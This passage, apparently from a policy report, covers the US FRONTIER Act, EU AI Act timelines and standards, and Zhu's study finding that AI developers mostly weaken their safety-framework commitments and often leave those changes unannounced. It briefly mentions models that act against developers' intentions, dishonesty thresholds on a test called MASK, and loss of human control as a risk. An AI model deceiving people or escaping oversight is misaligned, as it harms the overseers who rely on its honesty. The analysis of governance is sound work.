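On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had dropped the time limit on the block and narrowed the block to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia criticised the bill for a three-year block and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill as introduced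 would have been worse by that measure, because its block had no end date.

The block's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing state laws. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that a law already in force is not new. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause, so the sponsors meant it to cover existing laws.

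In return, developers would face stricter duties than SB 53 imposes. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual independent compliance audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. They would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

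The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable. No state frontier law in force gives a governor or regulator comparable power to stop a company's internal work.

Some sceptics came to support the July bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had questioned preemption in the June draft, backed it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still saw flaws, but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The remaining disagreement was about whether a strong federal law should also prevent states from going further.

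Trahan changed her answer on 19 November, when she released a summary of a third version. This version would create a federal floor, preempting only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Deciding which laws are more protective could be difficult, because a state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but impose smaller fines.

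A floor would protect the Illinois audits and New York's 72-hour deadline if they exceeded the federal standard. It would also remove much of what the industry hoped to gain, because companies might still have to follow different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not".

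### What makes the process slow

Legislative calendars account for part of the delay. New York's legislature does most of its work between January and June, and Utah's meets for about seven weeks early in the year. A bill that fails in Utah in March has to wait until the next January. Congress works in two-year terms, and bills that have not become law by the end of a term lapse.

Committees slow Congress further. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), so its sponsors split it into eleven. The bills sent to the science committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

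The effect of lobbying is harder to measure because lobbying usually changes a bill's content as well as its timing. SB 1047 became milder after companies asked for changes, but Newsom still vetoed it. 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. Objections to the freeze helped produce a narrower bill seven weeks later, so outside pressure sometimes speeds up a revision that supporters of stronger rules want.

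Phase-in periods add time after a law passes. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers a year from enactment to publish one. Some of this delay has a practical reason, which is that few organisations can audit a frontier developer today. The bill would have a federal watchdog report every year on whether there are enough auditors.

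States have moved quickly when they had a text to copy. Wiener could draw on SB 1047 and on frameworks the companies had already published, and Hochul on SB 53. Illinois took less than ten weeks from the legislature's vote to the governor's signature. The first law took much longer than the later ones, which came after legislators had agreed on the basic duties.

Congress can also act faster when it attaches a measure to a bill it has to pass. In November 2026 a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia prompted lawmakers to draft limits on chip exports for the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported including them. Supporters of preemption tried the same approach twice in 2025 and failed, which suggests that it works only when a measure already has broad support.

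### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was still reworking the bill at the start of December and might advance it without Obernolte because he had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

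Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They are more likely than the outgoing Republican majority to accept a federal minimum standard that leaves stronger state laws in place. But Trump remains president, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in frontier safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

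The FRONTIER Act will also compete with other proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, and Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut their systems down. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House in November and supports independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. More bills could lead to a stronger law or divide the people who want one.

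States may act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia's bill in Utah shows that interest in AI laws isn't confined to one party. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Even if Congress had passed the July version on its first day in January 2027, the deadline for publishing frameworks would have fallen in January 2028, 1,567 days after Anthropic's first policy. If Congress takes another year and keeps the same phase-in period, the federal gap will exceed five years.

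## How long have European law and technical standards taken?

The European Union's duties on general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 683 days after Anthropic's first safety policy and five months before California's SB 53 did. The law as a whole has taken much longer, since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before any developer had a safety framework. Technical standards have been slower still. The EU requested standards on ten subjects, none of which concerns frontier models, and by the start of December 2026 it had recognised a standard on only one.

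### From proposal to enforcement

The AI Act applies in stages. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Step | Date | Days since the proposal | Days since Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | 881 days before it |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | 317 |
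| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 | 683 |
| Commission can fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 1,048 |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 2,416 | – |
| Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 2,660 | – |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers' safety frameworks don't cover these uses, so there is no company policy from which to measure the delay.

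Both starting dates give a misleading measure of how long the EU took to regulate general-purpose models. Counting from April 2021 includes a long period when the draft had no rules for such models. The EU looks quick if the count starts with Anthropic's policy, but legislators had already been working on the Act for 881 days by then.

The member states added general-purpose AI to their version of the text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of what it called foundation models. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators were still arguing about frontier models in the final weeks before they reached a deal in December.

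June 2023 is therefore a better starting point for judging the legislators' speed. The duties began to apply just under 26 months after that vote. In California, SB 53 began to apply about 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, so the EU was not much slower once it had a text that dealt with these models.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before these rules began to apply. GPT-5 doesn't qualify for that grace period because OpenAI released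 it five days after the rules began to apply.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the Act repeatedly targeted a kind of AI that developers then moved beyond. After general-purpose models overtook the 2021 draft, legislators added a threshold for training compute. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering. His criticism is fair for the 2021 draft but weaker for the final Act, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

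### The code of practice

The Act sets out what developers of general-purpose models must achieve but leaves most of the method to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each.

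The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after work on it began. That was 69 days after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties applied. The drafters were probably able to work this fast because companies had already tried many of the ideas in their own frameworks.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under it, a developer must write a Safety and Security Framework, based on the same kind of if-then commitments that companies had been making voluntarily since 2023. The developer must also state which risks would be unacceptable, and may not go ahead with a model while its risks are unacceptable.

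The code goes beyond some company frameworks by requiring every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But as in SB 53, developers choose most of their own thresholds.

The code also regulates how a developer organises its safety work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that signatories must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report, which includes a checklist for developers, came out more than fifteen months after the code, so guidance on following a finished text can take longer to produce than the text itself.

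Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties, while other companies must show this another way. By early August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

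Developers that sign send their frameworks to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it requires developers to publish their frameworks.

### How a harmonised standard is made

Harmonised standards play a similar role for high-risk systems but have a stronger legal effect. If a company follows one, regulators and courts presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The code of practice gives no such presumption, although the European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool.

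*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022; updated July 2025) describes six steps in the process. First, the Commission writes a request, consults the standards organisations and other interested groups, and must get approval from representatives of the member states. The Commission released a draft request for AI standards in May 2022 and adopted the final one on 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, accepted it.

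The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its members, who are technical experts. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules bar them from revealing the drafts. They must reach consensus before a draft can move to the next stage.

The third step is a public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments. Countries may disagree about whether to tighten or loosen a passage. The experts then look for a compromise, reject one side or remove the disputed passage, which can leave part of the Commission's request unanswered. If the comments are very negative, the experts may have to rewrite the draft and hold a second enquiry.

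The national bodies then hold a formal vote. If they approve the standard, CEN and CENELEC publish it. After that, the Commission checks it against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies can buy and use the standard once it is published, but they get the presumption of conformity only after the citation.

One AI standard, EN 18286, has been through the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control the design, documentation and maintenance of its AI systems. Its enquiry began in autumn 2025 and the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation to 14 October. The process took nearly 41 months from the Commission's request to the citation.

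Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. A company can't use the standard to show that its system is accurate, resists cyberattacks or allows enough human oversight, because those duties are in other articles.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission wanted all the standards by 30 April 2025. In August 2024 the committee's chair expected to finish by the end of 2025, but by October 2025 the target was the last quarter of 2026. The expected finish had moved back by a year in fourteen months, so it was hardly any closer.

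The Commission replaced its request in June 2025, partly because the first one referred to the draft Act rather than the final text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later, which the committee also missed. Its slides for the member states, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave August 2026 as the new deadline. At the start of December 2026, nine of the request's ten subjects still had no recognised standard. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

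The standards have taken long partly because acceptable risk is hard to define for AI. Article 9 of the Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and a standard has to explain how a company should judge this. Pouget and colleagues contrast this with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead and a laboratory can test a sample against it. High-risk AI ranges from exam marking to border control, and its makers have no comparable record of past products. The standards will therefore probably describe how experts should reach a judgement rather than set a number that a system must meet.

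Existing international standards are of limited help to the committee, because the Commission allows it to use them only if they are compatible with the Act. International risk-management standards usually deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives rather than the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act addresses.

The committee's size slowed it further. People from more than 20 countries take part, representing companies, researchers, consumers and civil society groups, and many had never written a standard. Involving more people gives a standard wider support but makes agreement harder. The work is unpaid, so organisations that can afford to lend staff have an advantage, which is one reason critics think large technology companies have too much influence.

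In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed the committee to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. If it skipped the vote, the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. EN 18286 went to a formal vote despite the option to skip it.

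Complaints about secrecy have continued despite the pressure to move faster. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How late standards delayed the law

The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products a year later. By mid-2025 it was clear that most standards would not be ready by the first date. Poland proposed a pause that June, and the Commission said it did not rule out a postponement.

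Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission issue "common specifications", official rules that companies can follow until a standard is ready. The Commission had shown no sign of doing so by July 2025. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of EU digital rules. Late standards were therefore an important reason for the delay, but probably not the only one.

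The Commission proposed linking the duties to the standards. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after it confirmed that enough support was available, with final dates in case it never did. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Talks broke down on 28 April 2026 over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026).

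The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties on AI in products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took about 250 days to go from proposal to law in force, compared with 1,198 days for the AI Act itself.

According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Without standards, each company must decide for itself what risk is acceptable, and it may not learn that it was wrong until a regulator tells it. It might pay for one set of procedures in 2026 and a different set when the standard arrives. Some countries also had no authority to answer questions and no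 approved body to certify products.

Industry groups also argued that it was fair to give companies more time, because the Commission had missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves", as quoted in the IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026).

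Opponents of the delay can point out that the standards are voluntary. The Act sets out the duties, and companies can meet them without a standard, though less predictably. Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since August 2025 with only a code of practice. The delay also means that job applicants rejected by a faulty system must wait another sixteen months for the protection the Act promised. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of digital changes in November 2025.

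The delay will also affect which systems the Act covers after December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay means that another sixteen months of products can qualify. Missing standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but a much weaker reason to permanently exempt the products they launch in that time.

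The fixed dates reduce the incentive to delay the standards, since the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The timing still looks tight. The draft standard on risk management reached its enquiry in May 2026. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did, about a year from enquiry to citation, companies will have roughly seven months to use it before the duties begin.

The amendment weakened some parts of the Act and strengthened others. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, only to support them in learning about it. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It did not change the main duties on general-purpose models or the dates when they apply, so it does not show that the EU weakened its rules for frontier developers.

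### How other standards bodies compare

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, although its committees can choose shorter schedules. EN 18286 took about five months longer, including the Commission's review, so the European committee is slow compared with AI development but not compared with other standards committees.

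The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is faster. In July 2021 it asked for comments on a general framework for managing AI risks, and it published the framework in January 2023 after two drafts. In October 2023 President Joe Biden gave it 270 days to write a companion document on generative AI, and NIST published it on the last day.

| Document | Start and end points | Months |
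|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Commission's request to citation | 41 |
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal to publication | About 36 |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Call for comments to publication | 18 |
| EU code of practice | Opening of drafting to publication | 9 |
| NIST's generative AI guidance | President's order to publication | 9 |

NIST can move quickly because one agency writes the text without needing votes from national bodies. The chairs of the EU code had a similar advantage. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, so disagreements matter less because a company can ignore a recommendation it dislikes. A European committee has more reason to argue over each sentence because courts may later rely on it.

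Very few of these documents deal with frontier models. The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work in general, and a developer can be certified under it without setting any capability threshold. In January 2025, NIST issued a second draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful foundation models for purposes such as building weapons. The EU's code of practice covers safety frameworks in more detail than either, but it isn't a formal standard.

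As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose models. If it asked in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take legal effect in mid-2030. The committee might save time by starting from the code of practice, but its members would still have to agree on how to measure dangerous abilities in models that do not yet exist.

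## Have the written safety commitments weakened in the meantime?

When developers change an existing commitment in a safety framework, they loosen it about three times as often as they tighten it. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found this by comparing successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. The developers made substantive changes to 306 commitments, and in 230 cases (75 percent) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. They also added 173 new commitments, and the later frameworks often cover more than the earlier ones.

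### How Zhu traced the commitments

Zhu's collection contains 43 framework texts and nine companion documents. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu left out seven smaller or earlier revisions, five of which Anthropic had published with redlines.

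The study analyzes individual commitments, meaning any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A plain description of what the company does counts as a full-strength commitment, because readers of a policy take it as a standing promise.

Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted any commitment without a predecessor as an addition.

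Zhu counted only material changes, so new wording of the same strength didn't count. If a developer tightened one part of a commitment and loosened another, Zhu recorded the whole as weakened. Excluding these 54 mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent.

### Existing commitments became looser, but developers added new ones

The table combines Zhu's counts for each developer. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved.

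| Developer | Revisions traced | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

The "strengthened" column adds up to 77, one more than Zhu's total implies. The error is in the numbers for one DeepMind revision and does not change the 75 percent figure.

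That percentage covers only the commitments that changed. The twelve earlier texts contained 536 commitments, counting each one once for every revision it went through. Developers weakened about 43 percent of these, strengthened about 14 percent and left the other 43 percent unchanged.

Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened. The exceptions were Meta's revision, DeepMind's April 2026 update from version 3.0 to 3.1, and an xAI revision that changed only four existing commitments. No single company accounts for the overall result. Leaving out Anthropic, which has the most weakened commitments, lowers the share of weakenings to 67 percent, and leaving out any other developer keeps it between 73 and 78 percent.

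If additions count as gains, however, developers made about 250 gains and 230 losses. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had more losses than gains, while xAI had almost equal numbers of each. The overall surplus of gains depends on Meta, which made a third of all the additions. The other six developers together had 219 losses and about 180 gains.

Meta's April 2026 revision shows how much added commitments affect the measured share of weakenings. Of the 49 commitments in its earlier framework, Meta weakened 11, strengthened 13 and left 25 unchanged, so 46 percent of the changes to existing text were weakenings. Meta also added 57 commitments. With these included, the 11 weakenings make up only 14 percent of the 81 material changes, and the framework looks much stronger than before.

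But one of those 11 weakenings affected the most important decision in the document. For a model with a high risk of helping to cause a catastrophe, Meta changed the instruction from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the old text also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new text requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu classed the change as a mixed case.

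Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also raised Meta from sixth to fourth place and lowered xAI from fourth to seventh. The index grades a company's overall safety work, including research and governance, so it is only weak evidence about the framework's text.

An added commitment is also hard to assess, because it may be a new duty or a description of something the company was already doing. Zhu's method can't count a company's first framework as a gain, since there is no earlier version to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and concluded that the industry's commitments had expanded. That can happen even if the companies that made commitments first are weakening theirs.

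### What the changes look like

The five changes below come from Zhu's collection. The last column shows what each developer's own account of the revision told readers.

| Framework | Earlier text | Later text | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI will continue to enable external research and government access | OpenAI may use outside evaluators at its discretion | No mention |
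| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold mentions AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold mentions progress well above "historical rates" | Thresholds "sharpened" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Interval adjusted, direction not given |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release high-risk models | Deploy them with mitigations | Change stated |
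| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest in under half of cases on a test called MASK | Judge whether each risk is acceptable | None published |

DeepMind revised its threshold for models that speed up AI research. It removed the "2x" figure, which it had given only as an example, so it could already have treated a smaller speed-up as substantial. The removal has attracted attention because the figure made the threshold easier to check from outside. The revision also removed the years 2020 to 2024 as the baseline, which makes a speed-up harder to measure.

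A third edit to the same sentence may matter more than the other two. The earlier threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way, while the later one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. On a literal reading, DeepMind now crosses the threshold only once the model has sped up research, rather than when it builds a model that could.

Under OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's Preparedness team was to manage safety drills and help arrange third-party auditing. The second version, from 2025, requires outside checks of the company's security but doesn't commit OpenAI to an audit of whether it follows the framework. The beta's short reference to auditing might not have covered that either.

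The revision also removed persuasion from the framework's main risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle manipulation through its terms of service, restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and monitoring for violations after release, according to Fortune (2025). Terms of service mainly restrict customers and don't commit OpenAI to testing how persuasive a model is before release.

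Fortune also reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with suitable safeguards. The new policy is looser only if the risk remaining after safeguards is greater than the old limit allowed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed that the new version had "stronger requirements" for sufficiently reducing severe risks.

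Some of the new text filled gaps. According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a high level of hacking ability now triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The post also notes that no other category triggers them and that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level.

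Meta had already changed its framework once without changing the version number. In March 2025 it replaced the version 1.1 file with one that covered only models more capable than any existing one, whereas the old file also covered models that matched the most capable. The new file also tied Meta's promise not to release a model to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". Zhu found no other material differences in files that developers had replaced under the same label.

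### How much developers reveal about their changes

Most of these changes are hard to discover from what the developers publish about them. Zhu sorts material changes into three groups to calculate a "silent revision rate". A change counts as announced if the developer's account makes both the change and its direction clear, partly announced if the account mentions only the topic, and silent if it doesn't mention even the topic.

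The rate has a strict and a lenient version:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

In its account of its 2026 revision, Meta announced 27 of the 81 material changes, partly announced 20, and did not mention 34. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67 percent (54 of 81) on the strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 42 percent (34 of 81) on the lenient count, which excludes them.

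Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes, and the other four were all xAI's. The eight contain 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64 percent on the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 30 percent on the lenient measure, which excludes them. Microsoft had the highest strict rate, 86 percent, because it fully announced only three of its 21 changes. DeepMind's April 2026 revision had the lowest, at 48 percent.

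Length does not make an account more informative. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, but readers still could not identify 58 of its 86 material changes. DeepMind got its better result with a 358-word list. Accounts with more separate items tended to reveal more, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, they did not identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The unidentified share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first.

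On the lenient reading the difference almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30, so developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. But when they did mention a change, they were less clear about weakenings than strengthenings, more often naming the topic without making clear that the commitment had become looser. For example, a reader who saw that DeepMind had "sharpened" its thresholds would know which part had changed but might expect the new thresholds to be stricter.

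The omissions may not be deliberate, since developers also failed to identify 62 percent of the commitments they added, which they had no obvious reason to hide. Zhu suggests that the people who write these accounts think in themes and lose track of individual commitments. That would explain why so much goes unreported, but not why weakened commitments are reported less often than added ones. Zhu explains this difference with a theory from the sociology of organisations that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, and so describe what they have added more readily than what they have loosened. Zhu does not claim to know anyone's motives, and staff may just be more enthusiastic about new measures.

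Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also warned readers not to rely on the list of changes in OpenAI's appendix because it was incomplete. For example, none of the list's twelve items mentions a new footnote on models made by compressing or further training an existing one. Under that footnote, the new model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original is below the "high" threshold.

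### How reliable the count is

Zhu counts every change equally. Microsoft's longer interval between discussions counts as one weakening. Anthropic originally promised to pause when it could not yet meet its safeguards, and its 2024 decision to promise instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" also counts as one. Most readers would give Anthropic's change far more weight. Nobody has yet weighted the 306 changes by their likely effect on safety, so the 75 percent figure doesn't measure how much protection the public has lost.

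The method may also make weakenings easier to find than strengthenings. Plain descriptions start at the highest level of obligation, so their wording can become weaker but not stronger. A developer can still strengthen one by widening its scope or lowering its threshold, but if it writes the stronger measure as a new passage, Zhu records an addition rather than a strengthening. This is another reason to quote the 75 percent together with the 173 additions.

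A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then judged 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Later Zhu re-examined 249 entries on which repeated runs of the model had disagreed with the codes. These checks weren't independent, because Zhu had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result.

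Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty entries. They put the share of weakenings at 78 and 77 percent, compared with 85 percent under Zhu's codes for the same sample. They agreed closely with Zhu on what had happened to each commitment, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether developers had announced the changes, agreement was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

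The re-examination supports the same conclusion. It lowered the share of weakenings only from 77 to 75 percent and the strict silent rate from 67 to 64 percent, but it lowered the lenient silent rate from 53 to 30 percent. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore much more secure than any exact figure for how many changes developers failed to mention.

All the models that did this work came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, but the results don't seem biased in its favour. In Zhu's final coding, 88 percent of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments weakened them, a higher share than at any other developer except OpenAI (94 percent).

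The silent rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the texts. Splitting one commitment into three can make one unreported change count as three. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

The 75 percent figure describes what happened to these frameworks, but there is no comparison with other industries to show whether it is unusual. Banks or airlines might also loosen most of the internal rules they revise, for instance because a first version tends to be too detailed.

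Zhu found only eight commitments that had been moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations, and excluding them leaves the share of weakenings at 75 percent. One was Anthropic's plan for security audits, which originally called for independent experts to attack the company's systems periodically. The companion document keeps regular tests and independent review but describes them in more general terms.

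That check can miss commitments that return later. Zhu did not look for OpenAI's dropped commitments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, because OpenAI published it thirteen months after the revision. The framework's contents page lists harmful manipulation among the risk tiers and shows a section on input from external experts. OpenAI had removed or loosened its commitments on both subjects in 2025, so at least part of what it dropped may have returned there.

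### How the frameworks score against other industries' practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, compares each of the twelve frameworks with a fixed standard based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

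Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. Zero meant that the document did not mention the subject, 50 that it addressed the subject with important gaps, and 100 that it met the highest standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

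Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18 and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

These scores are low partly because the standard is ambitious, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, so every company could improve a good deal, at least on paper, by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

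The scores measure what a company promises in its framework, not whether it keeps those promises or whether the measures work. Meta finished one point ahead of DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating also based on other evidence, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The difference comes partly from Meta's more explicit commitments to threat modeling and to monitoring released models.

Vague frameworks also make weakening harder to detect. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what qualifies. A company can therefore become more tolerant of risk without changing the wording, and neither of the two studies would detect the change.

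### What the researchers found at xAI and Google DeepMind

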